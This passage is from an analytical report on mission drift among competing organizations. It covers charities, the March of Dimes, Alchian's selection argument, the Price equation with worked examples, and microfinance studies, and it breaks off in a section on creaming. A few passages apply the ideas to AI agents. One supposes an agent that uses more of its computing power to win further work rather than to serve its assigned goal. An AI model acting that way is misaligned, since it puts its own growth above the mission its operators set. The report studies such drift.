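# Objective drift among autonomous organizations that compete for the same mission

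## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Objective drift is a lasting shift in an organization's behavior away from its stated mission. Researchers who study nonprofits call it mission drift and have mostly studied it within single organizations, where leaders grow cautious or staff begin to do whatever funders will pay for. But when several organizations state the same mission and draw on the same money, staff or computing power, those that work hardest to grow may end up with most of the resources, even if none of them changes its behavior. The question is whether competition does favor growth over the mission, and what a funder or designer can do about it.

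Suppose five charities tutor children in the same city and apply to the same donors, who give $5 million a year in total. Each charity starts with $1 million a year. Four of them spend 85 cents of every dollar on tutoring. The fifth spends 70 cents on tutoring and the 15-cent difference on extra fundraising, so its budget grows 12% a year relative to each of the others. After ten years it gets about $2.2 million of the $5 million, and after twenty about $3.5 million. Total spending on tutoring falls from $4.1 million a year to $3.9 million after ten years and $3.7 million after twenty, even though no charity has changed how it divides its budget.

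These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that the donors' total never changes. If the fifth charity had instead brought in gifts that nobody would otherwise have made, the other four would have kept their $1 million each, and tutoring would receive about $4.9 million after ten years. A charity that pursues growth can therefore help the mission, at least while it raises new money rather than taking money from charities that would have spent more of it on children.

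A few terms make this easier to discuss. The *mission* is the goal that an organization states and for which funders pay it. *Growth* is an increase in the resources it controls. Its *mission share* is the fraction of those resources that goes to the mission and not to its own growth or upkeep: 85% for four of the charities, 70% for the fifth. For a whole population the useful figure is the mission share of all the resources taken together, so that a large organization counts for more than a small one. In the fixed-total version that figure falls from 82% to 74% over twenty years, while a plain average over the five charities stays at 82% throughout. (Mission share measures where the money goes. A charity with a low share could still be the better tutor.)

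Drift is defined as lasting, so a charity that spends heavily on fundraising for one bad year does not count. Scholars also try to exclude honest changes of mission. *Breaking Good?* (Meyer, 2025), a review of three decades of research on nonprofit management, reports that the field treats mission drift as a cardinal sin but "mission shift" as a legitimate response to a changing environment. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, as the history of an American polio charity shows below.

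### What makes an organization autonomous

Most charities are autonomous in the sense that they have no owner. According to Meyer, many scholars define nonprofits as private, voluntary and self-governing organizations that do not distribute profits, though the definition is disputed. Since nobody has a claim on the surplus, nobody has an owner's reason to watch the managers or an owner's power to replace them. Regulators can intervene over fraud, but they rarely deal with a slow change of priorities. Having owners does not guarantee control over managers either. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, compare political parties with publicly held corporations, where managers are supposed to represent the shareholders but can likewise escape their control.

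AI-run organizations are autonomous in a different way. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps toward an assigned goal, and an AI-run organization is a business, charity or fund in which such agents make the daily decisions. It may well have a human owner with full legal power to shut it down, but the owner does not review most decisions before they take effect, and may have delegated them to avoid having to. For both the charity and the AI-run organization, the people who could correct it see mostly accounts and results, and the strongest influence they have is often deciding whether to keep paying.

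### Three routes to drift in a population

A population can drift through adaptation, selection or entry. Adaptation is change inside existing organizations, whether deliberate or not. One of the four frugal charities might notice the fifth one's success and hire its own fundraising director. Selection occurs when some organizations grow, survive or attract imitators more than others, as in the example above. Entry changes the population by adding new organizations, and its effect depends on who founds them. A field with a rich and visible leader may attract different founders from a field of small, struggling charities.

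A funder needs to know which of these is causing the drift. Training boards or tying a director's pay to the mission addresses adaptation. Neither would have helped the five tutoring charities much, because no director changed course and the donors moved the money.

### Adaptation: Michels, Merton and the polio charity

The best-known early account of drift inside an organization came from Robert Michels, a German sociologist who had served in the Social Democratic Party and left it disillusioned. *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book on political parties, begins by noting that ten thousand members cannot meet in one room, so they must delegate. At first they control their delegates closely. A league of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect its chief, and its representative needed a written authority signed by every member before opening wage talks. As the organization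 grows, though, the work requires legal knowledge, administrative experience and practice in public speaking. Members who lack these can no longer check what the officials do. The officials stay in office and come to depend on it for their living. They have a good deal to lose, since the alternative may be manual labor, to which 40 of the 141 students at the Berlin party school in 1910–11 had to return.

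Entrenched leaders could go on working for socialism, so rule by a few is not in itself drift. In Michels's argument, as Tolbert and Hiatt explain it, drift follows once the leaders' livelihoods depend on the organization's survival, because they then avoid anything that might provoke the state into breaking it up. That includes much of what a revolutionary party would otherwise do. Sociologists came to call this goal displacement.

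Michels thought the process was inevitable, but later evidence suggests otherwise. Tolbert and Hiatt describe a classic 1956 study of the International Typographical Union, a printers' union that kept two rival factions and replaced its officers fairly often. Its officials earned little more than its members, and the members could force a vote on an issue. Printers' odd working hours also led them to socialize with each other, which kept them talking about union politics. Nobody can say which of these conditions mattered most, because the union had all of them at once.

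Robert Merton, an American sociologist, described a kind of displacement that, unlike Michels's, doesn't depend on leaders protecting their jobs. In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, he argued that a bureaucracy needs officials to apply its rules reliably, so it trains officials to do this and promotes those who do. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake and keep applying them even when doing so defeats the rules' purpose. A tutoring charity might require a signed attendance form at every session to show donors that it took place, and end up turning away children whose parents never sign.

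The polio charity was the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later known as the March of Dimes. David Sills studied it in a 1957 book, and Tolbert and Hiatt summarize the usual account of the case. By the time a vaccine arrived in the 1950s, the foundation had full-time staff, long-term contracts for facilities and great skill in managing volunteers. Instead of disbanding, it took up birth defects, a much broader problem that it was less likely ever to solve completely.

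The foundation's archives complicate the case. Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, found that the foundation's leaders began looking for a new cause in 1953, before the vaccine had been shown to work, and announced one only in July 1958, after Sills's book had appeared. They considered arthritis, mental health, the common cold, dental health and juvenile delinquency, among others. The new cause had to keep the volunteers and suit a fundraising model built on small gifts from very many people. A planner wrote in 1954 that contributions often rested on "fantasy hope", and that even a slight promise of an eventual cure would sustain it. Staff also objected that the foundation would have to refuse care to the largest group of children with malformations, because medicine could do nothing for them. The foundation went ahead, and some journalists complained that it was now competing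 for donations with charities such as the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation.

It is debatable whether this was drift. The foundation announced its new mission openly, continued its polio work, and put money into a real medical problem. Closing down would also have meant losing a network of more than 3,100 county chapters. But the need to keep donors and volunteers strongly influenced its choice of new mission. Comparing an organization's behavior only with its current mission statement will miss this kind of change, because the statement changed along with the behavior.

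### Selection: change without anyone changing

Each of these accounts requires something inside the organization to change. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) showed how much can happen without such a change. He challenged the assumption that firms maximize profits, arguing that under uncertainty no firm knows which action would do that. But firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever they intended.

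He illustrates this with travelers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving. If someone moves the gasoline to another road, the pattern of travel changes, although no traveler has changed route.

Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells a researcher that he has not adjusted his workforce. The average firm still ends up using less labor, because firms that happen to use less labor for their capital now have lower costs and survive more often. Similarly, we cannot rule out drift by selection among charities even if every director sincerely reports that the mission comes first.

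Alchian also warned against inferring why winners succeeded from the winners alone. He used a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the early winner and loser are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. Similarly, if a large old charity spends heavily on fundraising, that is weak evidence that fundraising made it large. To judge whether it did, one has to know how many charities started, and how the ones that spent heavily and failed compare with the rest.

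Selection changes a population in a consistent direction under three conditions. The members must vary in some trait, the trait must persist or pass to copies (inheritance), and it must affect which members survive, grow or get copied. Alchian named the counterparts for firms: imitation in place of heredity, innovation in place of mutation, and positive profits in place of natural selection. For charities and AI agents they look like this:

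| Condition | Among charities | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Charities divide their budgets differently | Agents differ in underlying model, instructions, memory or tools |
| Inheritance | Staff, habits and budgets carry over from year to year, and other charities imitate them | An operator copies the model and its instructions |
| Differences in survival or copying | Donors give more to some charities than to others, and some close | Operators give some agents more money or computing power, run more copies of them, and switch others off |

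Charities and firms copy each other imperfectly. Alchian thought this useful because imitators sometimes find something better by mistake. An operator can copy an AI agent exactly and within minutes, so a trait that attracts resources can spread much faster through a population of agents than through a population of charities, and without being altered by copying errors. Selection also needs variation, which among agents may be scarcer than accurate copying. If every agent runs on the same model, selection can act only on differences in their instructions, memories and tools.

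Charities differ from Alchian's firms in one large way: a firm's customers generally use what they buy, while a donor may pay for tutoring that someone else's child receives and never learn whether it was any good. A charity's survival therefore depends on what donors can see and like, which may or may not match what serves the mission.

Sociologists took up selection in 1977, when Hannan and Freeman proposed it in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* as an alternative to the then dominant view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. They thought the pressures against changing an organization's structure were so strong that models of competition and selection were needed. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) reviews the work that followed and states the school's main principle that organizations change little once founded, and populations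 change mostly because some organizations start and others die.

This kind of resistance to change supplies the inheritance in the table. If charities rewrote their priorities every year, donors who favored one this year would have no lasting effect on what the population does. Singh and Lumsden's review also covers an argument that selection itself produces the resistance. According to this argument, people prefer to deal with organizations that are reliable and can account for what they do. Reliability comes from doing things the same way each time, which makes an organization hard to change. An old charity's priorities should therefore be hard to change, whether it has a high mission share or is devoted to growth.

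The strong form of the principle looks doubtful as a general rule, because a large, well-established polio charity remade itself within about five years. This school was only beginning to study change inside organizations when Singh and Lumsden wrote. Its focus on organizational births and deaths is also too narrow to explain drift, since none of the five tutoring charities closed and the money shifted through growth alone.

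### Entry: who starts the next one

Alchian pointed out that how common a type of organization becomes depends on the probability that someone tries it, which is the question of entry, and the probability that it survives once tried. Research reviewed by Singh and Lumsden suggests that foundings at first encourage more foundings, because they show that a field is promising and make the type of organization seem legitimate. Later, crowding discourages founders. A closure can also help newcomers by freeing resources, but a wave of closures deters them.

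That work is about how many organizations start, but drift also depends on what their founders want. The success of the fifth tutoring charity could attract people who mainly want to run something large. It could also lead one of its own tutors, out of annoyance, to found a sixth charity that spends almost nothing on dinners and grant writers. Entry can therefore raise or lower mission share while selection and adaptation are also changing it. Someone who knows only that a population's mission share has fallen from 82% to 74% cannot tell which of the three was responsible. With records for each organization, the Price equation, an accounting identity, can separate selection from change within the organizations.

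## Separating selection from change inside organizations

An average can fall even while selection is pushing it up. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows this by simulating populations of 1,000 singers, each of whom learns from five members of the previous generation. In the first version, singers with simple songs attracted more pupils. In the second, pupils chose teachers at random but forgot some of the difficult parts. In the third, pupils preferred teachers with elaborate songs but forgot so much that their own songs were still simpler. The average song became simpler in almost the same way over 20 generations in all three versions.

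Similarly, the average mission share among charities could fall even while donors consistently favor those with a high share, if every charity's own share is slipping. A funder who saw only the average and tightened its grant criteria would be trying to fix donors' selection, which already worked.

George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that separates the effect of selection from the effect of change inside organizations. It applies to any population whose members one can follow between two dates. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, used it to study the productivity of Danish firms. It also works for charities, with mission share in place of productivity.

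### The Price equation for organizations

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

- *z* is an organization's mission share at the start, and Δ*z* is the change in it by the end.
- *w* is its growth factor, the budget at the end divided by the budget at the start. A charity that grows 10% has a *w* of 1.1.
- A bar, or the letter E, means an average in which each organization counts in proportion to its starting budget. The average *w* is therefore the growth factor of the whole pool of money.
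- Δ*z* with a bar is the change in the population's average mission share. The average at the end uses the budgets at the end.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of growth and mission share. To get it, take each organization's distance from the average *w*, multiply by its distance from the average *z*, and average the products. It is negative if organizations with a low mission share tend to grow faster.

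The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures adaptation. The adaptation term gives more weight to organizations that have grown, because their changes affect more money.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let *q* be an organization's share of all the money at the start and *q′* its share at the end. Then

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum (q'-q)\,z + \sum q'\,\Delta z$$

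The left sum measures the effect of reallocating money while every mission share stays at its starting value. The right sum measures the effect of changes in the mission shares, using the final allocation of money. Since *q′* equals *q* times *w* divided by the average *w*, these sums are the selection and adaptation terms in another notation.

### A worked example

Four charities each start with a budget of 100. The ones that spend a smaller share of it on the mission grow faster, and that share also falls by 0.05 at each charity.

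| Charity | Budget | Growth factor | Mission share | Mission spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 → 100 | 1.0 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 90 → 85 |
| B | 100 → 110 | 1.1 | 0.80 → 0.75 | 80 → 82.5 |
| C | 100 → 130 | 1.3 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 70 → 84.5 |
| D | 100 → 140 | 1.4 | 0.60 → 0.55 | 60 → 77 |
| All four | 400 → 480 | 1.2 | 0.75 → 0.685 | 300 → 329 |

Charity A's growth factor is 0.2 below the average and its mission share is 0.15 above, so its product is −0.03. The products for B, C and D are −0.005, −0.005 and −0.03. The average of the four products is the covariance, −0.0175, and dividing it by 1.2 gives the selection term, −0.0146. The adaptation term is −0.05, because every charity's mission share fell by that amount. The two terms add up to −0.0646, which lowers the average mission share from 0.75 to 0.685.

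So adaptation accounts for more than three quarters of the drift here, and a funder should look first at what is happening inside the charities. If the growth factors were reversed, with A growing by 40% and D not at all, the selection term would become +0.0146, but the average would still fall, to about 0.715. The same thing happens with Nettle's pupils and their elaborate teachers.

### Drift and harm to the mission

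Total mission spending still rose, from 300 to 329, because the charities' combined budget grew from 400 to 480. Duthie and Luque (2025) give the general relation for biological populations in *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, where the new total equals the starting size times the average growth factor times the new average of the trait. Here that is 400 × 1.2 × 0.685, or 329. If donors had given only 400 in total, divided in the same proportions, the mission would have received about 274.

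The average mission share falls to 0.685 in both cases, since it depends only on how fast the charities grow relative to each other. With a fixed pool, A's budget would shrink to 83 and D's would rise to 117. With the growing pool, no charity's budget shrinks, so a field can drift even while every charity in it prospers. Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that selection doesn't require competition for limited resources, only different rates of growth.

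Drift and harm to the mission are therefore separate questions. In this example, the pool grew by 20%, more than the roughly 9.4% needed to make up for the fall in mission share.

That doesn't make the drift free. At the old average of 0.75, a pool of 480 would have put 360 into the mission. Selection accounts for 7 of the missing 31 and adaptation for 24. But the 360 was never available if D's fundraising is what brought in the extra 80. The charities' accounts cannot show whether it did, or whether the money would otherwise have gone to charities outside these four. (A single interval also gives no credit to a charity that grows now in order to spend more on the mission later.)

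### Adding entry and exit

The basic equation covers only organizations that existed at the start. Frank gives a simple extension for newcomers. If they hold a fraction *p* of the money at the end, then

$$\Delta \bar z = (1-p)\left[\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}\right] + p\,(\bar z_{\mathrm{new}} - \bar z)$$

where *z* with the subscript "new" is the newcomers' average mission share. Suppose a fifth charity appears with a budget of 120 and a mission share of 0.9. The pool is now 600, so *p* is 0.2. Selection contributes −0.012, adaptation −0.040 and entry +0.030, and the average falls only to 0.728.

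This formula compares newcomers with the old average of 0.75. A newcomer with a mission share of 0.72 would therefore count as lowering the average, even though the existing charities have fallen to 0.685. Holm mentions the alternative of comparing organizations that enter with those that leave. Neither comparison is wrong, but anyone reporting an entry effect should state which one they used.

The selection term already accounts for exit, because a charity that closes has a growth factor of zero. Holm nevertheless counts closures separately, which seems wise for a funder, since keeping a good charity alive calls for different action from helping one to grow. On Holm's method, A's closure would contribute about −0.038 to the change in the average, which is minus A's share of the starting money (0.25) times its distance above the average (0.15).

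### What records the method needs

Holm's calculation requires a census of the population at each of the two dates. Each census must record every organization's size and mission share, and it must be possible to match organizations between the two. Deciding what counts as mission spending is the hard part, and the next section covers it.

The matching has to handle mergers and copies, and Frank's definitions allow for both. If two charities merge, each gets credit for a fraction of the merged budget. If an operator makes ten copies of an AI agent, all ten count as that agent's descendants. In that case, *w* is their combined resources relative to the original's, and the new mission share is the average over them.

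Cut-offs in the data can produce false entries and exits. Holm left out firms with fewer than eight full-time workers, so a firm that hired its eighth looked like a new firm. A register that lists only charities above a certain income has the same problem.

How strong selection looks also depends on how researchers measure size. In the productivity studies that Holm reviews, selection between firms usually looks weak when size is measured by sales and stronger when it is measured by employment. For charities, the natural measure is whatever they compete for. AI agents might compete for computing power rather than money, and weighting them by the wrong one could hide the selection altogether.

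The length of the interval has a large effect on the measured split between selection and change. Danish labor productivity rose by 16.8% between 2000 and 2008. Holm first treated those years as one interval and attributed 28% of the rise to the movement of labor between firms in the same industry. When the calculation was done year by year and the results were added up, that movement accounted for slightly more than the entire rise, and the contributions of entry and of change inside firms turned negative.

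Both results are correct. A firm's productivity in 2000 explains little of why it grew in 2007, so a single long interval misses much of the selection, along with firms that started badly and closed before 2008. Holm concludes that researchers arguably should not compare results from intervals of different lengths. A funder would do well to choose one interval, probably a year, before looking at the data.

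### The equation does not show causes

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers, even random ones. Critics have objected to this. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to a footballer's advice that you win by scoring more goals than the other team, and replies that a child learning the game needs to be told exactly this. That seems a fair defense of the equation as bookkeeping, but the equation can't forecast change, because this year's data don't include next year's growth factors.

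Separating selection from change inside organizations only describes what happened until someone adds an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that the same algebra lies behind the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists use to split a difference in average pay between two groups. One part comes from differences in characteristics like education, and the other from differences in how much pay goes with those characteristics. This split is also only a description without such an assumption.

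For the four charities, the selection term of −0.0146 is the change that would have occurred if the money had moved as it did and no charity had altered its mission share. But D may have grown by 40% because it moved 5% of its budget from the mission to fundraising. If so, the money would have moved differently had D kept its mission share unchanged, and the two terms are not independent effects that a funder could remove one at a time.

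Imitation creates a similar difficulty. If B copies D's methods, the fall in B's mission share is counted as adaptation, even though competition for donors prompted it. Nettle's setup links each learner to the person it learned from, so a popular teacher has many descendants, and D's influence on B would count as selection. Most analysts will instead link each charity to its own past, and a small selection term then doesn't show that competition is harmless.

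The split between selection and adaptation depends partly on which version of the equation is used. Suppose only D had changed, losing 0.2 of mission share. The standard equation gives −0.015 for selection and −0.058 for adaptation. Frank's 2012 paper includes an alternative version that doesn't weight the changes by growth, and it gives −0.023 and −0.050. The two versions differ by 0.008 because D both grew and drifted. Some economists report this amount separately, which is probably the most honest treatment when it is large.

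### Luck and quality

With only four charities, a single gift can greatly change the selection term. If a supporter of A dies and leaves it 40, A's growth factor rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and the selection term shrinks from −0.015 to −0.002. Either way, the equation exactly describes what happened to these charities in this period, but a funder who treats the result as evidence of what donors usually reward could be misled. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, warns that pure chance can inflate the covariance.

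A rough check for chance is to shuffle the growth factors among the charities and see how often the selection term is at least as negative as the real one. Four charities allow 24 arrangements, and the one in the table gives the most negative term, so the probability is 1 in 24, or about 4%. This is suggestive at best, and it is the lowest probability the test can give with four charities. A larger population or several more years of data would help. Gardner's version of the equation replaces actual growth with expected growth to remove chance effects, but researchers still have to estimate the expected growth.

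Conversely, the selection term can be large even when growth is only weakly related to the trait. Among Danish firms between 2007 and 2010, Holm found a correlation of only 0.03 between a firm's productivity and its later growth, yet selection accounted for 83% of the rise in average productivity. The covariance equals the variance of the trait times the slope of growth on the trait, and productivity varied so much between firms that even a weak relationship with growth raised the average considerably. Donors who barely notice mission share could likewise cause substantial drift in a field where it varies widely.

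A charity may also grow because of another trait that happens to accompany a low mission share. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016) call this confounded selection in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*. Suppose an examiner scores the four charities on how much a child learns in an hour of tutoring, and A, B, C and D get 1, 2, 4 and 5. If donors look only at this score, and each point adds 0.1 to a charity's growth factor, the growth factors are the same as in the table, and so is the selection term of −0.0146. But here the donors are rewarding good tutoring, and the best tutors happen to have high overheads. A rule against funding charities with a low mission share would take money from the ones that teach children the most.

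As a remedy, Holm and colleagues propose regressing growth on several traits together, which gives the effect of each while holding the others constant. The covariance of growth and mission share then splits into a part due to mission share itself and a part due to quality. In this example, the part due to mission share would be zero.

With real data on four charities, the regression would be useless, because quality and mission share have a correlation of −0.99 and any error in measuring either would swamp the result. The regression needs a population that includes some frugal charities with good tutors and some wasteful ones with bad tutors. Choosing the traits also requires judgment. *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* makes the related point that equations of this type, like statistical models, can contain too few terms or too many.

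### Selection inside organizations

So far, this report has treated the change inside a charity as a single number, but a charity is also a population of departments and staff, which grow and shrink. Frank shows that one can replace each organization's Δ*z* with a second Price equation, and put another inside that if the data allow. *Spatial Selection and the Multiscale Dynamics of Urban Change* (2025) does this for incomes in Illinois, from groups of city blocks through counties to a whole metropolitan area.

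Charity C's mission share fell from 0.70 to 0.65 as its budget grew from 100 to 130. Suppose it has a tutoring department that spends everything on the mission, and an office for fundraising and administration that spends nothing on it. Tutoring's budget grew from 70 to 84.5, a factor of about 1.21, while the office's grew from 30 to 45.5, a factor of about 1.52. Neither department changed what it does, so the entire fall of 0.05, which counted as adaptation in the table, was selection between departments.

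C's mission share would also have fallen to 0.65 if both departments had grown by 30% but the tutors had begun spending about 7% of their department's money on filling in forms for donors. Limiting the office's budget would address the rivalry between departments, but it would not reduce the spending on forms.

Selection at the two levels can also work in opposite directions. Donors might favor charities with a high mission share while, within each charity, the department that brings in money wins the budget arguments. Gardner notes that the mathematics does not guarantee that either level will prevail, so one has to measure both.

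The analysis can also include a level above the organization, and omitting it can mislead. Danish labor productivity grew by 3.4% between 1992 and 1999. Using a one-level calculation, Holm attributed about 53% of this growth to selection between firms. When Holm separated the industries, selection between firms in the same industry contributed 64%, while the movement of labor toward low-productivity industries subtracted 22%. For charities, the equivalent of an industry is a field. If donors shift from a cause that is cheap to administer to an expensive one, the average mission share falls, even if the most frugal charities in each field are growing fastest.

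*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the two-level equation to organizations in which people work alongside AI agents. The extended equation has separate terms for selection between groups, among the people within a group, and among the group's AI agents, plus terms for how the performance of each kind varies with the growth of the other. Separating people from AI agents is useful because selection can act much faster among the agents. But the equation has no term for change within an individual person or agent. If an operator rewrites an agent's instructions and the agent then uses more of its computing power to win further work, that change would have to be added as adaptation at the lowest level.

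## Measuring whether an organization has drifted

The Price equation requires a numerical measure of how closely each organization keeps to its mission. That number was given for the invented charities, but real charities publish accounts, mission statements and client counts, any of which can stay the same while the organization drifts.

### Spending ratios and mission statements

A charity has a good deal of discretion over the obvious estimate of its mission share, which is the fraction of spending that its accounts list as program costs. If a tutor spends an hour a day writing reports for donors, the manager can still book the whole salary to tutoring. A newsletter that gives parents reading tips and also asks for money could be listed as a program cost or a fundraising cost. Charities that compete on this fraction have a reason to count more of their spending as program costs, so the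 fraction may rise while actual spending on children falls.

Even when reported accurately, the share of spending that goes to programs doesn't show who receives the service. A tutoring charity could stop taking children who are two years behind in reading, give their places to children who want some practice before an exam, and still spend 85 cents of every dollar on tutoring.

Mission statements are easier to track over long periods. Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014), in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, studied charities in Minneapolis and St. Paul from 1980 into the 1990s. They coded each charity's mission statement for nine kinds of activity and 13 groups of beneficiaries, such as the elderly or people with disabilities. Before asking for the statement, they asked managers what their charities did. The managers' answers matched the statements closely for culture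 and recreation, but much more loosely for education.

Koch and colleagues then tested whether money changes missions. In their sample, neither the share of income from government nor reliance on donations and volunteers predicted what a charity's mission statement would contain four years later, given what it contained at the start. The missions of the nonprofits with which the charity exchanged information, staff or clients did predict it.

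That is some evidence against the usual fear about funders, but these categories are too broad to detect most drift. The charity that drops its weakest readers still lists education and children. The sample also consists of 155 charities that survived to the end of the study, out of 229 interviewed at the start. Koch and colleagues point out that charities that keep to their missions may survive longer, which would make the survivors look steadier than the whole population was.

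### Why a larger loan suggests drift

It is better to ask who gets the service. Researchers have pursued this question furthest in microfinance, which provides small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Most early microfinance lenders were nonprofits that aimed to reduce poverty, and many have since become commercial. Thousands of lenders have reported their figures to MIX Market, a public database.

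Few lenders measure how poor their clients are, so researchers use average loan size as a proxy. Poorer people usually ask for smaller loans, and lenders hesitate to risk large sums on them. A small loan takes nearly as much staff time as a large one and earns less interest, so a lender that needs to cover its costs has a reason to seek better-off clients. A rising average loan size therefore looks like a move away from the poor.

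Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On mission drift in microfinance institutions*, argue that two harmless practices can also raise a lender's average loan size. Lenders often start a client on a small loan and allow a larger one after each clean repayment, so the average rises as loyal clients borrow again. A lender may also cross-subsidize, using the profit from loans to better-off clients to fund more loans to the poor. Armendáriz and Szafarz reserve the term mission drift for a lender that finds better-off clients profitable and crowds out poor ones. CGAP's *Commercialization and Mission Drift* (2001) had already asked whether the larger loans of regulated lenders in Latin America reflected a maturing clientele or drift.

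Their model shows how hard it is to tell these apart from outside. In slightly simplified notation, a lender with capital *K* chooses how many poor clients (*N*₁) and better-off clients (*N*₂) to serve:

$$\max\; N_1+\delta N_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad K=c_1N_1+c_2N_2$$

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the net cost of serving one client of each kind, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the lender values a better-off client relative to a poor one. Suppose the lender has $1 million, a poor client costs $100 and a better-off one costs $80. It can serve 10,000 poor clients or 12,500 better-off ones. If δ is 0.7, the lender values the 12,500 better-off clients as much as 8,750 poor ones, so it keeps serving the poor. If δ is 0.9, it values them as much as 11,250 poor clients, so it switches entirely to better-off clients.

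Now suppose that each better-off client brings in $20 more than it costs to serve them. Five thousand of them would yield $100,000, enough to serve another 1,000 poor clients. A lender with δ at zero, which cares only about the poor, would therefore take them on. Its average loan would rise, as it does for the lender that stopped serving the poor, so an outsider who saw only the average could not tell the two apart.

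Differences in income also distort comparisons of loan size between countries. Among the ten largest lenders in 2007, the four that named poverty reduction as their main mission had an average loan of about $175, against $1,065 for the other six. But all four were in Asia, and income per head in Latin America was nearly three times as high. As a percentage of income per head, using 2006 figures, the averages were about 25% and 35%, so most of the sixfold gap came from where the lenders worked.

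Armendáriz and Szafarz suggest a more direct check, which is whether a lender crowds out poor clients as it grows. This requires an agreed definition of poverty and a count of poor clients at two dates. Without that count, using the average first loan to new clients, relative to local incomes, would at least remove the effect of repeat borrowing, though not the effect of cross-subsidy.

### What the microfinance data show

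If drift were general, the average loan should have grown across the industry. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, found no such increase among 379 lenders in 74 countries, using rating agencies' data from 1998 to 2008. Average income per head in developing countries nearly doubled over the same period. Lending to groups, which reaches poorer clients, became more common, but the lenders' preference for women, another common sign of a focus on the poor, weakened somewhat. Loans tended to be larger where profit or cost per client was higher, so a push for profit could still produce drift unless the lender also cut its costs.

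Critics most expect to find mission drift among commercial lenders. *A Model of Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2008) describes one way it could happen. A profit-seeking funder enters a field where donors had cared only about poverty, and offers money competitively. Lending to the poorest earns less, so a lender that wants this money has to consider moving to larger loans.

The broadest test is *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, which uses MIX Market data on 2,102 lenders in 114 countries from 2002 to 2016. It compares lenders that call themselves profit-oriented with the rest, controlling for size, age, the previous year's result and conditions in the country. The statistical method is also meant to account for reverse causation, since a lender may become commercial because it is already doing well.

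Being commercial had no clear effect on profitability. It increased the number of borrowers about fourfold (a rise of 1.383 in the logarithm). It also raised the average loan by 1.378 times national income per head, which the study treats as a sign of mission drift.

I would not put much weight on the second number, because the average loan in the whole sample is only 0.75 times income per head.

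The estimate is also imprecise. It is significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 2.9. A second measure, which compares a lender's share of its country's borrowers with its share of lenders' assets, showed no clear effect. That measure is extremely noisy, though, so the lack of a clear effect is weak evidence too.

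Such a comparison may also pick up differences that existed from the start. Serrano-Cinca, Fuertes-Callén and Cuéllar-Fernández (2022), in *The Relationship Between Microfinance Mission Drift and Financial Returns to Stakeholders*, show how much this can matter. Using six years of data for each of 534 lenders in 80 countries, they related two signs of drift, larger loans and fewer women borrowers, to the salaries, taxes and interest that lenders paid, each as a fraction of assets.

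Salaries averaged 9% of assets. They were 0.6 percentage points lower at lenders whose average loan was larger by one year's national income per head, and about 0.45 points higher at lenders with ten percentage points more women among their borrowers. This is plausible because small loans need more staff. Larger loans also went with lower taxes (0.1 points), lower interest paid to banks (0.7 points) and higher interest paid to savers (0.1 points).

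But when Serrano-Cinca and colleagues compared each lender only with itself over time, none of the four links with loan size was statistically significant. The links seem to reflect lasting differences between kinds of lender. A lender with large loans may always have made large loans, and calling it "drifted" assumes that its loans were once smaller, which the data don't show.

Whether competition for money threatens the poor depends partly on whether serving them costs the lender anything. *A meta-analysis examining the nature of trade-offs in microfinance* (Reichert, 2016) collected 274 findings on financial and social performance from 61 studies. Of these, 96 (35%) contained at least one significant trade-off between the two. When each pair of indicators is counted separately, 118 of 554 (21%) showed a trade-off. Chance would produce about 2.5% in that direction under the usual significance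 test, so the trade-off looks real in some settings, although most comparisons did not show it.

Whether a trade-off appeared depended greatly on the measure. Nearly 93% of comparisons between clients' poverty and a lender's expenses showed one. Comparisons with profit showed one far less often, probably because many lenders charge poor clients higher interest to cover the extra cost. Results also varied with the source of the data. A trade-off appeared in 30% of findings from MIX Market, where lenders report on themselves, and in 64% of findings from data that researchers had collected. Reichert counted only the direction and significance of results, so the analysis gives no average size for the trade-off, and a small study that missed a real effect counts as evidence against a trade-off.

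### Creaming and competition for money

Creaming means serving the clients who are easiest to help instead of those who need help most. It is harder to see than a change in loan size because the clients may look alike on paper. Suykens, Hvenmark and colleagues (2025), in *More Easy to Serve Inc*, asked managers about it directly in a survey of nonprofits between March and September 2022. They received 559 responses from Flanders in Belgium, 535 from Sweden, and 349 from Hawaii and Arizona in the United States. The researchers chose the two states because they differ so much.

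On a nine-point scale, managers rated how much they agreed with the statement "Sometimes, my organization prioritizes easy-to-reach individuals over individuals with more complex demands." Of the 751 who answered, 20.4% agreed to some degree, including 2.3% who agreed totally. Another 19% were neutral, and 32% totally disagreed.

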